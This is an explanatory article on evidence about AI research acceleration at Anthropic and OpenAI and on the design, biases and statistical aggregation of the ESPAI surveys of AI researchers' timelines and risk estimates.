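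Readers can check very little of this. Anthropic removed evidence from METR's hundred-page report, including the analysis of what might slow progress down. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and could help others go faster. He accepts that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. The graph of test scores is public, but readers have to trust METR on the 80%, and METR depends on Anthropic for access.

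Staff estimates of their own productivity add almost nothing to the other evidence. In informal polls, staff with access to Anthropic's best internal model estimated on average that it made them twelve times as productive. METR gave this very little weight. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and criticised a staff survey for its small sample and wording. People are bad at this kind of estimate. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer.

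Counting code is more objective, but harder to interpret. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, fed this into several standard economic models, and all of them implied that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's effective output. He assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. Even if he is right, doubling each researcher's output may not double a company's rate of progress, because the researchers still have to share the same computers for experiments.

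In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the private version was much less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. In September, Anthropic still found no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI. Around that time, according to Zvi, the technical document for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

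On 10 November, Anthropic told American regulators that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, which bases the decision on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress. A day earlier, the company had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was unsure. The two statements are compatible because the policy covers expected progress as well as observed progress. The November announcement is therefore partly a forecast, and it would be wrong to cite it as a measurement that overturned the one from September.

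### Other explanations

The most interesting objection is that Anthropic's recent acceleration may come from the same advance in training that OpenAI made a year earlier, rather than from AI assistants. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's scores on the Epoch index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores did the same only in late 2025, so each company has sped up once, by about the same factor. Nobody credited AI assistants with OpenAI's acceleration, because the assistants of 2024 were not good enough.

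METR agrees that other causes mattered in late 2025 but argues that they cannot explain why the speed-up has lasted. But by nostalgebraist's reading, OpenAI's faster slope has held roughly steady since 2024, so a change in training methods can evidently have lasting effects. The public version does not settle this question, though METR may have had a good answer in the evidence that Anthropic removed.

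The shape of Anthropic's curve is open to dispute too. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at the first Mythos model, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, fits quite well. METR has argued against a jump with no change in slope, but this fit combines a jump with a steeper slope. The estimates Anthropic published in the spring vary widely with where the line bends. Progress became 1.86 times as fast if it bends at Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast if it bends one model later, at Opus 4.6. The second figure depended heavily on Mythos Preview, which scored roughly eight points above a model released two months before. At the earlier pace of about 15.5 points a year, that gain came about four months ahead of trend.

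Anthropic's index may also favour the work that AI does best. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that it contains more coding and more tasks in which the model acts on its own than Epoch AI's index, which leans more on mathematics at the top end. He thinks Anthropic's is better for spotting signs of a feedback loop. Naam would object that any benchmark a computer can mark selects for tidy problems, which he thinks partly explains the gap between benchmark trends and real work. METR warns that its index could exaggerate the improvement for this reason. It also warns that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

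*Research acceleration* (2026), an OpenAI study published on 18 November, tracks the company's use of AI agents, its researchers' activity and its results. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI found only a small increase in its rate of progress on a measure much like Anthropic's index, even though many employees were using AI worth tens of thousands of dollars a day. If heavy use of AI were enough to double the pace of research, OpenAI should have seen a larger increase.

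OpenAI's log-perplexity scores show a far sharper change. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to them. The score fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. The scores cover only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that they hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, even though OpenAI's models improved enormously over that period through later training. The earlier slope was therefore low partly because OpenAI was making its progress in those later stages. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the bend is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that it tested the models on a small amount of text. OpenAI attributes the acceleration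 mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to automation.

A few more releases should help separate these explanations. If Anthropic has belatedly made the same training advance as OpenAI, its scores should stay on their new straight line, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If AI is compounding its own progress, Anthropic's line should keep getting steeper, and OpenAI's should start to bend upwards too.

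## Choosing whom to survey and how to ask

Benchmarks record what AI systems have already done, so forecasters who want a date for human-level AI also ask researchers what they expect. The results depend on who replies and how the questions are worded. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a useful example because AI Impacts has documented most of its design choices and kept nearly all the questions the same since 2016.

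### From a list of papers to a set of answers

ESPAI's organisers invite people who published at a leading AI venue in the previous year. In 2016 and 2022 they used two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 they added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR). Survey designers call such a list of people a sampling frame, and anyone who is not on it cannot take part.

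For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, but 1,607 of those addresses did not work. They sent an announcement, an invitation and at least four reminders, and offered everyone $50 after a trial showed that payment brought in more replies. In total, 2,778 people answered at least one question, or 15% of the working addresses and 13% of the names.

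| Round | Venues | Respondents | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 352 | somewhat above 15% |
| 2022 | 2, half of the authors | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 | 6 | 2,778 | 15% |
| 2024 | 6 | 2,052, of whom 1,580 analysed | 10% |

The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports that the organisers sent 19,874 invitations for the 2024 round and got 2,052 responses. They then removed nearly a quarter of the respondents, whom they had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. Some of the people who didn't respond were presumably invited by mistake too, so the response rate among the intended population was at least about 8% (1,580 of 19,874). AI Impacts describes this round as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, though its own 2023 round was larger.

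Asking everyone every question would take too long, so software assigns the questions at random. In 2023, for example, each person gave dates for only four of the 39 tasks. Random assignment also lets researchers test wordings. Two randomly chosen groups should hold the same opinions on average, so if they answer two versions of a question very differently, the wording is the likely cause.

Grace (2025) explains in *FAQ*, a post defending the survey's methods, that only about a quarter of respondents answered a question about extinction within 100 years because the others got a slightly different version. Some critics have mistaken this design for a lack of answers, but the three versions received 2,637 answers in total in 2023.

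Finally, the organisers screen the replies. Someone who gives a 60% chance of an event within ten years and 40% within twenty has made a mistake, because the chance can't fall as the period gets longer. In 2023 they discarded 555 answers of this kind. Including incomplete and non-numerical answers, they dropped about 1,350 of 17,793 answers about dates, just under 8%. They corrected obvious slips, such as "2033" where the form wanted a number of years. If someone wrote "never", they entered 100 million years, because discarding "never" answers would have removed the most sceptical respondents and made the forecast too early.

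### Who is missing from the list

A list of authors leaves out people who don't publish. According to Portfolio, the organisers think researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented in the 2024 sample, because these companies publish less and less at the six venues. Their staff work with models outsiders haven't seen, so they may know something about timing that other researchers don't. The heads of these companies expect much faster progress than the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. If their employees agree with them, a fuller sample would give earlier dates. But executives have products to sell, which gives them a reason to predict fast progress, and their employees may be more cautious.

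People in industry were also less likely to reply when invited. In 2023, their share of respondents was 61% of their share of non-respondents.

Recruiting by reputation does not solve this. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 AI risk specialists using the Delphi method, in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. Of the 227 who gave their type of employer, 102 worked at universities and nine at frontier AI companies. Such a panel is also biased, because people who have spent years working on AI risk are likely to think it is serious.

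ESPAI's respondents are less senior than news reports tend to suggest. The organisers write to every author they can reach, and in 2023 the median respondent had worked in their area of AI for five years. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average person contacted. Seniority seems to make little difference to opinions about risk. Grace and colleagues found that 58% of all respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 56% of those with more than 10,000 citations and 48% of those with twenty years or more in their field.

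Expanding the survey from two venues to six also made little difference. In 2023, respondents from the two original conferences gave a date for HLMI within about three months of everyone else's. The expansion therefore can't explain why the forecast moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023.

### What a 10% response rate allows

In 2024, respondents on average gave about an 18% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. The average for everyone invited is:

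average for all = r × respondents' average + (1 − r) × non-respondents' average

Here r is the response rate, which was 10%. Nobody knows the non-respondents' average, so the formula gives a range:

| If non-respondents' average answer is | The average for everyone invited is |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.8% |
| 5% | 6.3% |
| 9%, half the respondents' average | 9.9% |
| 18%, the same as respondents | 18% |
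| 100% | 91.8% |

Without information about the people who didn't reply, the average could be anywhere from about 2% to 92%. Kauk (2026) notes in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that individual researchers' answers in the 2023 round ran from 0% to 100%.

Surveying more people would not narrow this range unless a larger share of them replied. The 2024 figure is based on 1,489 answers, which keeps the sampling error below about two percentage points in either direction. But sampling error accounts only for chance variation in a random sample, and people decided for themselves whether to respond. If half of those invited had replied and their average answer had been the same, the range would still run from 9% to 59%.

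It is very unlikely that the other 90% would all have answered 0% or all 100%. More realistically, they might be half as concerned as the respondents, which would make the true average 10%. That would still be striking, but lower than the average the survey reported.

### Evidence about the people who did not reply

Comparing respondents with non-respondents on publicly available traits can help narrow the range. Grace and colleagues did this for the 2023 survey, using random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Women were 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and people in Asia were 84% as likely to reply as the average.

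An imbalance distorts the result only if the groups also disagree. Suppose people in industry make up 20% of respondents and about 33% of non-respondents, and give an average answer of 12% while academics give 18%. The respondents' average is then 16.8%, and the corrected average for everyone is 16.1%. In fact, industry and academia had the same median answer on extinction, so the correction would probably be even smaller. Women gave less extreme forecasts in both directions, but they were only about a tenth of the population. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others and had a median of 10% on extinction, compared with 5% for Europeans and North Americans, so more replies from that group would have made the results more alarming.

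This kind of correction assumes that academics who ignored the email have similar views to those who answered, so it can't detect whether worried people in every group were more likely to reply.

The wording of the invitation makes it less likely that people chose whether to take the survey based on their views about extinction. The email gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so people who hadn't heard of the survey wouldn't have known that it asked about extinction. In 2023, 492 people opened the survey and left without answering anything. They could have seen at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% finished. If the extinction questions had annoyed many people, more of them would have given up.

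The invitation emails did not mention extinction, but they named the organisers and linked to earlier rounds, which had been widely discussed. In 2022 Grace tried several combinations of logos, including those of the University of Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about AI. Each combination got a response rate of 8% to 9% before reminders. She was mainly trying to get more replies and says this was not a careful experiment. People who think all speculation about the future of AI is a waste of time can also delete the email without knowing that the survey asks about extinction.

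In 2024 the organisers asked non-respondents why they had not responded. Only twelve replied, and two of them objected to the effects they expected such research to have. Grace suggests that as many as 10% of non-respondents might have refused for this kind of reason, though she thinks the share is unlikely to be that high. Even if it were, and all of these people would have answered 0%, the average would fall only from 18% to about 16%.

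Her best evidence comes from respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. In 2023, their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. They are unlikely to have taken the survey to promote a cause, so campaigners did not produce the 5% median.

That doesn't settle the average, because a minority of very high answers can raise it. People who had thought a lot about the subject had a median of 9%, but the paper's appendix is unclear about how much they differ from the rest. One table reports that 71% of them gave more than a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. The next table reports a median of 5% for the same outcome among those who had "thought more". If these are the same people, as they appear to be, the two figures can't both be right, since the first implies a median above 10%.

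All of these comparisons use data from 2023, when 15% of people replied. The response rate fell to 10% in 2024, which leaves more room for bias. Grace suggests testing for bias more directly by paying some people much more than $50 and seeing what difference it makes. If the extra replies resembled the others, the people who still didn't reply would be much less of a concern.

### How wording changes the answers

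These are the main wording experiments from the 2023 round:

| Wording | Result |
|---|---|
| In how many years will the chance of HLMI be 10%, 50% and 90%? | 50% chance in 17 years |
| What is the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years? | 50% chance in 34 years |
| HLMI: machines do "every task" better and more cheaply | 50% chance by 2047 |
| FAOL: "all occupations are fully automatable" | 50% chance by 2116 |
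| Extinction or similar from "future AI advances" | Median 5%; 47% gave at least 10% |
| The same from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | Median 10%; 51% gave at least 10% |
| The same from "future AI advances", "within the next 100 years" | Median 5%; 41% gave at least 10% |

**Years or probabilities.** The first two questions are like asking a builder when there will be an even chance that the kitchen is finished, or asking how likely it is to be finished by June. Anyone with a settled opinion should give answers that fit together. The researchers' answers do not. Those who named years implied that HLMI was more likely than not within 20 years, while those who gave probabilities implied that it was less likely than not. (The HLMI question stops at 40 years where the others go to 50, because of an early mistake that the organisers kept for consistency.)

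The 2016 and 2022 rounds showed the same pattern. A form offering periods of 10, 20 and 40 years may make longer waits seem normal. Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight. The well-known 2047 date therefore combines two groups' answers, which were 17 years apart.

**Tasks or occupations.** The gap between HLMI and FAOL was 104 years in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024, so it is not limited to one sample. The questions differ in more than their definitions. Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues "without major negative disruption". The FAOL question, unlike the HLMI question, follows others in which respondents estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job they think will be among the last to go. Thinking about jobs that are hard to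 automate may lead respondents to give later dates.

The organisers had tested the survey on volunteers who thought aloud as they answered. Based on those tests, they suspect that people may think of physical work when asked about occupations but not when asked about tasks, or may take FAOL to mean that employers have actually replaced everyone. A future round could test the first explanation by asking about surgeons and truck drivers before the HLMI question as well as before the FAOL question.

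The three versions of the extinction question all ask about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could lead there, so the second version should get lower answers than the first, but it got higher ones. The difference between 47% and 51% could be chance, but the 2022 medians were also higher for the second version, at 10% compared with 5%. Perhaps naming a specific cause makes the disaster easier to imagine. The 100-year limit in the third version lowered the answers, as it should.

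Some changes of wording make no difference. In 2023, half the respondents to a question about AI safety research saw an extra example, about reducing bias in AI models. Their answers were statistically indistinguishable from those of the other half.

Framing effects distort comparisons between survey rounds less than they distort the forecasts themselves. If a wording always leads people to give dates that are too late, it does so in both 2022 and 2023, and the error largely cancels when one round is subtracted from the other. The 13-year shift in the HLMI forecast is therefore more reliable than either year's forecast, provided similar people responded both times.

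### Criticisms and replies

**Researchers are not trained forecasters.** Grace agrees, and thinks the results are rough estimates at best. She replies that governments already rely on guesses about AI whenever they decide how to regulate it, and that the guesses of thousands of informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of a few officials. She adds that the survey disproves the claim, once common, that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction.

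She is right about the second point, since a survey is the proper way to find out what people think. It's harder to say whether the dates are accurate. The paper points out that the average of many poor guesses can be quite accurate, but this works only if the errors go in different directions. When a change in wording moves a whole group's answer by 17 years, averaging within the group does not remove the error.

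**Respondents select themselves.** Grace argues that ESPAI's response rate is normal. One review of 199 surveys found a median of 26%, but predicted about 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. O'Donovan and colleagues got 4% in a similar survey of AI researchers in 2025. These comparisons show that ESPAI's organisers did a competent job, but a survey with a normal response rate can still have a large bias. Grace's figures on people who skipped questions or dropped out are much more convincing, because so few did either. The evidence from respondents who had thought little about AI's social impact also refutes the claim that activists produced the 5% median.

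**The questions are vague.** Grace concedes part of this. "Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" covers both human extinction and a world where people survive without any power. Nobody can tell how much of the probability respondents assigned to each outcome, and some written comments suggest that many had something other than literal extinction in mind.

**The questions are leading.** She replies that half of the respondents were asked about everyday problems such as misinformation and inequality before the survey mentioned extinction, and that the direct question about extinction came at the end. That answers the charge that the survey dwells on extinction, but asking for the probability of an event still draws attention to it. Portfolio describes another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when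 they could write whatever they liked. The two results are compatible, because someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about deepfakes. So ESPAI can't show how much time researchers spend worrying about extinction.

**People who say 5% may mean something far smaller.** In a 2023 study, Karger and colleagues gave college graduates examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked them to state the risk from AI as "1 in X" odds too. Their answers were nearly a million times lower than with the usual wording. Grace replies that people who think the risk is tiny but feel obliged to give a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. She also points out that many respondents gave answers much higher than 5%, which are hard to explain as attempts to express a tiny number.

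This is a reasonable but incomplete defence of the 5%. Her other argument, that the effect has been seen only once, is a reason to repeat the experiment. ESPAI already assigns its wordings at random, so the organisers could test for the effect by asking some of the researchers for a "1 in X" answer.

### Reading a survey headline

Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* opens by saying that AI has a 5% chance of becoming uncontrollable and wiping out humanity, but no respondent was asked that. The question covered disempowerment as well as extinction, and the version about losing control had a median of 10%. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* relies on the HLMI wording. The article also gives 2037 as the date by which FAOL has a 10% chance, but omits the 50% date of 2116, which would have shown readers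 how much the wording matters.

Specialists make such mistakes too. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of panellists would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario, and the average answer was 23%. Its report at first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected the wording after a critic known as titotal objected. If every panellist were certain that exactly 23% of the panel would say "rapid", the average answer would be 23%, but no panellist would expect a majority to say so.

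Before repeating a survey result, it's worth checking a few things:

- Read the question as respondents saw it, with its definitions, and see whether the headline leaves part of it out.
- Look for other versions of the question. If they gave very different answers, quote them too.
- Find out whether the number is a mean or a median. People like round numbers, so a median can leap when opinion has barely moved. Between 2023 and 2024 the median on the general extinction question doubled from 5% to 10%, while the share giving at least 10%, across all three versions, rose only from about 47% to 51%.
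- Find the response rate and work out what the result would be if non-respondents were half as worried, or expected AI twice as late.
- Check who was on the list of people to invite, and who had no chance of being on it.
- Look up when people answered. AI Impacts collected the 2024 answers in December of that year but didn't publish them until September 2026.
- If the headline is about a change, make sure that both surveys asked the same question of the same kind of people.

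## Combining many answers into one forecast

The forecast of a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 comes from a calculation on 1,714 sets of answers, and other reasonable calculations on similar answers give other dates. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, used this method for the 2016 survey, and the 2022 and 2023 rounds kept it:

1. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability.
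2. The analysts fit a smooth curve to each respondent's three pairs, showing the chance that HLMI will exist by any given year.
3. For every year, they average the probabilities on all the curves.
4. The headline date is the year in which the averaged curve crosses 50%.

The result is called a mixture distribution. It is the forecast of someone who thinks one respondent is right but has no idea which.

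### Fitting a curve to three answers

Analysts need whole probability curves because half the respondents give probabilities for set years and the other half give years for set probabilities, and the two kinds of answer can't be averaged directly. Curves also make survey rounds comparable, since "within ten years" means a different date in each round.

ESPAI has used the gamma distribution, which spreads the probability over future times t like this:

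density at t = t^(k−1) × e^(−t/θ) / (Γ(k) × θ^k)

Here k sets the shape, θ stretches the curve over more or fewer years, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability 100%. If k is 1, the curve is exponential, and an event that hasn't happened yet has the same chance of happening every year. If k is above 1, the yearly chance starts near zero and rises towards a ceiling. If a project has k stages, each taking θ years on average and equally likely to finish at any moment, its completion date follows a gamma distribution.

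Suppose someone gives HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. These were the median answers in 2023 to the three questions that gave a probability and asked for a number of years. A gamma curve with k = 1.5 and θ = 17 fits them well, reaching those probabilities after about 5, 20 and 53 years.

A curve with two adjustable numbers can match two of a respondent's answers exactly, but usually not three. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 data and found that the typical fit was acceptable but more than 15% were extremely poor. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which reduced the respondent's 10% doubt to 0.02%.

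He blames the fitting rule, which minimises the squared differences between the respondent's probabilities and the curve's. By that rule, moving someone from 90% to 99.98% is no worse than moving them from 50% to 60%. He prefers the log loss:

log loss = −Σ [p × log q + (1 − p) × log(1 − q)]

Here p is the respondent's probability, q is the curve's, and the sum is over the three points. Under this rule, the penalty for the first of those two errors is about 26 times the penalty for the second.

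A gamma curve also has to reach 100% eventually, so it can't represent someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that HLMI will never exist. The organisers enter "never" as 100 million years, whereas in 2022 they used the latest date that any other respondent gave. People who were asked for probabilities had no year to fill in, so a complete sceptic could only answer 0% three times, and someone who expects HLMI in 200 years could give the same answers. The curve fitted to those answers must still rise at some point, but they don't indicate when. This makes little difference to a date like 2047, but a lot to dates centuries away.

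### Three respondents, three answers

Suppose three people give HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 5, 20 and 100 years respectively, and each person's forecast follows an exponential distribution. A person whose median wait is m years then gives HLMI a 1 − 2^(−t/m) chance of arriving within t years.

| | Years to 10% | Years to 50% | Years to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First respondent | 0.8 | 5 | 17 |
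| Middle respondent | 3 | 20 | 66 |
| Last respondent | 15 | 100 | 332 |
| Average of their probabilities | 2 | 18 | 175 |

At 18 years the three probabilities are 92%, 46% and 12%, which average 50%, so the median of the averaged forecast is 18 years. The median of the three individual medians is 20 years, and their mean is about 42 years. A journalist could report 18, 20 or 42 years as what the group expects.

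Averaging the probabilities also widens the range of dates. The averaged curve reaches 10% sooner than the middle respondent's and 90% much later, because most of the early probability comes from the respondent with the earliest forecast and most of the doubt that remains in later years comes from the one with the latest.

If the last person instead says "never" and the analyst enters 100 million years, the averaged curve crosses 50% at about 23 years instead of 18, the median of the medians stays at 20, and the mean of the medians jumps to 33 million years. Entering a billion years would change only the mean, which is why Grace and colleagues found that their forecast did not depend on the number they chose. But the averaged curve levels off at a probability of two-thirds, so a 90% date would be meaningless.

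In real surveys, too, the mean can be much later than the median. Among people asked in 2023 for the year with a 50% chance of HLMI, the median answer was 20 years away and the mean was 1,310 years away. For FAOL, the median was 70 years and the mean was 784,000. Müller and Bostrom's survey of 2012 and 2013, published as *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), found a median of 2040 and a mean of 2081 for its own version of HLMI. Its means were less extreme partly because the form accepted no year after 5000, though people could tick "never".

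As in the example, averaging ESPAI's probabilities gives a somewhat earlier date than the median answer. Among respondents asked for years, the averaged curve reaches 50% after 17 years, while the median answer was 20. Among those asked for probabilities, the median answer was 50% at 40 years, while the averaged curve reaches 50% after 34.

### Adamczewski's reanalysis

Adamczewski made three changes to the calculation. He replaced the gamma distribution with flexible curves that pass through all three of a respondent's points, took the median probability in each year instead of the mean, and merged the HLMI and FAOL answers into one forecast. His table compares the result with the older method:

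| Forecast | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, older method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, older method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL merged, his method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The published 50% date for FAOL is 2116, not 2110. The curve is so flat at that point that a difference of about three percentage points or less would account for the six years.)

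The combined forecast changed little when Adamczewski tried the log loss, his flexible curves and two other standard families, the Weibull and the generalised gamma. Most of the original fits were good enough, though he says he doesn't fully understand why the bad ones had so little effect.

Merging the two questions moved the 50% date more than any other change. His method gave 50% dates very similar to the published ones when he kept HLMI and FAOL separate. The merged date is 26 years later than the old HLMI date and 37 years earlier than the old FAOL date.

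Taking the median mainly narrowed the range. An equal-weight average of the two older curves would give about a 35% chance by 2050 and 65% by 2110, and would probably reach 50% in the 2070s, close to his own 50% date. His median curve gives only 20% by 2048, but 80% by 2103. In all his comparisons, the median gave a more confident forecast than the mean, with later dates for low probabilities and earlier dates for high ones.

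Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is an improvement. He chose it because it gives the same curve whether one takes the middle probability in each year or the middle year at each probability. The alternatives were worse. A few enormous answers, such as the 784,000, dominate any average of years. Some statisticians recommend the geometric mean of odds, which gives more weight to extreme opinions. If two people say 1% and 10%, it gives 3.2%, and if the first says 0.1% instead, it gives 1.0%, while the ordinary average only falls from 5.5% to 5.05%. But a single answer of exactly 0% makes the geometric mean zero, and many of ESPAI's respondents answered 0% or 100%.

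He could get round this by raising very low answers to a minimum and lowering very high ones to a matching maximum, but the result depends on the limits he picks. With limits of 10% and 90%, the result is roughly the ordinary average. So the ordinary average treats a person who says 0.1% much like one who says 10%. This loses information if the extreme answers are well considered, but it is a sensible precaution if they are careless.

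The mean seems the better choice for someone planning for the risk that HLMI arrives early. If a quarter of respondents think HLMI is likely within ten years and the rest think it very unlikely, the minority's answers raise the mean but have almost no effect on the median. The median better describes what a typical respondent thinks.

### What a single date hides

The headline date for HLMI would have been 2040 if the organisers had asked everyone for years, and 2057 if they had asked everyone for probabilities. Splitting the sample unevenly between the two questions would have given another date, with no change in anyone's beliefs.

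Merging answers into one curve can hide large differences between groups that were asked the same thing in different ways. In the case of shop assistants, people asked for the chance that machines could do the job by 2043 typically said 50%. Among those asked when the chance would reach 50%, about 85% named 2043 or an earlier year, so the first group's typical answer would have been unusually late in the second.

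Adamczewski wants to go further and merge the HLMI and FAOL forecasts, because people will quote one number whatever the survey's organisers do. Of 20 articles he looked at that cite the 2023 survey, seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six of those gave only HLMI, and none gave only FAOL. He also points out that Grace and colleagues already merge the answers from two ways of asking about dates, so they can't object to merging in principle.

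The merged date of 2073 depends partly on how the two questions are weighted, and nobody knows which question better captures what researchers believe. About 1,700 people answered the HLMI question and about 770 answered the FAOL one. Adamczewski resampled the FAOL answers to give the questions equal weight. Counting every answer once would have given HLMI more than two-thirds of the weight and produced an earlier date. The organisers do not use the merged forecast for their main dates. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives separate dates from the 2024 round, 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for FAOL.

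A combined date also doesn't show how much people disagree. In Adamczewski's merged forecast, a quarter of respondents gave less than a 1% chance by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%. For FAOL, the probabilities respondents gave for 2080 and 2100 fall into two large groups, one near 0% and the other near 100%. An average of about 50% for those years is a view that few respondents hold. Some of this spread comes from the different question wordings, so it overstates how much the researchers disagree.

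The shaded band on ESPAI's graphs is a 95% confidence interval for the average forecast. It shows how much the average might have changed with a different random sample of respondents, but readers can easily mistake it for the spread of individual forecasts. The band was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because more people took part, not because they agreed more. Adamczewski found that a band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole graph. He shades the middle half of the curves instead.

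Sarma and colleagues write that the 2023 survey "puts the median at 2047", meaning the year when an averaged curve reaches 50%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) instead reports the median expert's answer, so its dates are not directly comparable to that figure.

### What a survey should publish

Others can recompute a combined forecast only if the organisers publish:

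- the exact questions, and which version each respondent saw
- every anonymised answer as the respondent entered it, before any cleaning
- the rules for excluding or correcting answers, including what "never" became
- the type of curve, the fitting rule, and how the analysts combined and weighted the curves
- separate results for each version of a question, with the range of individual answers
- code that runs from the raw answers to the published graph.

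Grace and colleagues have put the questions and anonymised data for the 2022 and 2023 rounds of ESPAI online, and they registered their plan for the 2023 analysis in advance. Earlier descriptions were less full. Grace concedes that the 2022 write-up was terse, and the original code was hard to use because it consisted of notebooks that somebody had to run by hand in an undocumented order.

Adamczewski rewrote the analysis code, and in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts invites anyone to run their own analysis with the new version. Users can switch between the mean and the median, or separate the question versions, by changing a few settings. However, his flexible curves rely on a proprietary method, and the code gets them from a paid service. He has stored the fitted curves for the 2023 data, so anyone can reproduce his results for free, but fitting the same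 kind of curve to a new survey would require that service. Since the choice of curve made so little difference, a gamma distribution should work nearly as well.

For a one-sentence summary, Adamczewski recommends giving two points on the curve, such as a 20% chance of HLMI by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This is much better than giving a single year, but it leaves out the earlier part of the curve, such as the 10% chance by 2027.

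## What surveys of AI researchers have found

In 2016, AI researchers' pooled forecast put an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) at 2061. By the end of 2024 the date was 2042. These are the main results from the four rounds of ESPAI:

| Answers collected | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of FAOL by | Median chance of extinction or similar disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
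| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2136 | not asked |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 5% |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 5% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 10% |

The last column shows answers to the most generally worded question, about "future AI advances". The 2016 survey did not include that question, but its median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of HLMI would be "extremely bad". The 2016 organisers reported full automation of labour (FAOL) as 120 years away, or about 2136. Portfolio gives 2059 as the HLMI date from the 2022 survey, but the table follows Grace and colleagues, who put the 2023 date 13 years earlier than the 2022 date.

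AI Impacts collected the newest survey answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. The respondents had not seen GPT-5, which came out eight months after they answered, or any of the models behind the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic. Someone who thinks AI has progressed surprisingly fast since then should expect the same people to give an earlier date today.

### Changed minds or changed samples

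Portfolio points out that the expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years in the first survey round to 18 in the latest. Eight years of that 27-year drop reflect the time between the rounds, since an unchanged forecast of 2061 would still have shortened the wait to 37 years. The other 19 years reflect a change in the forecast.

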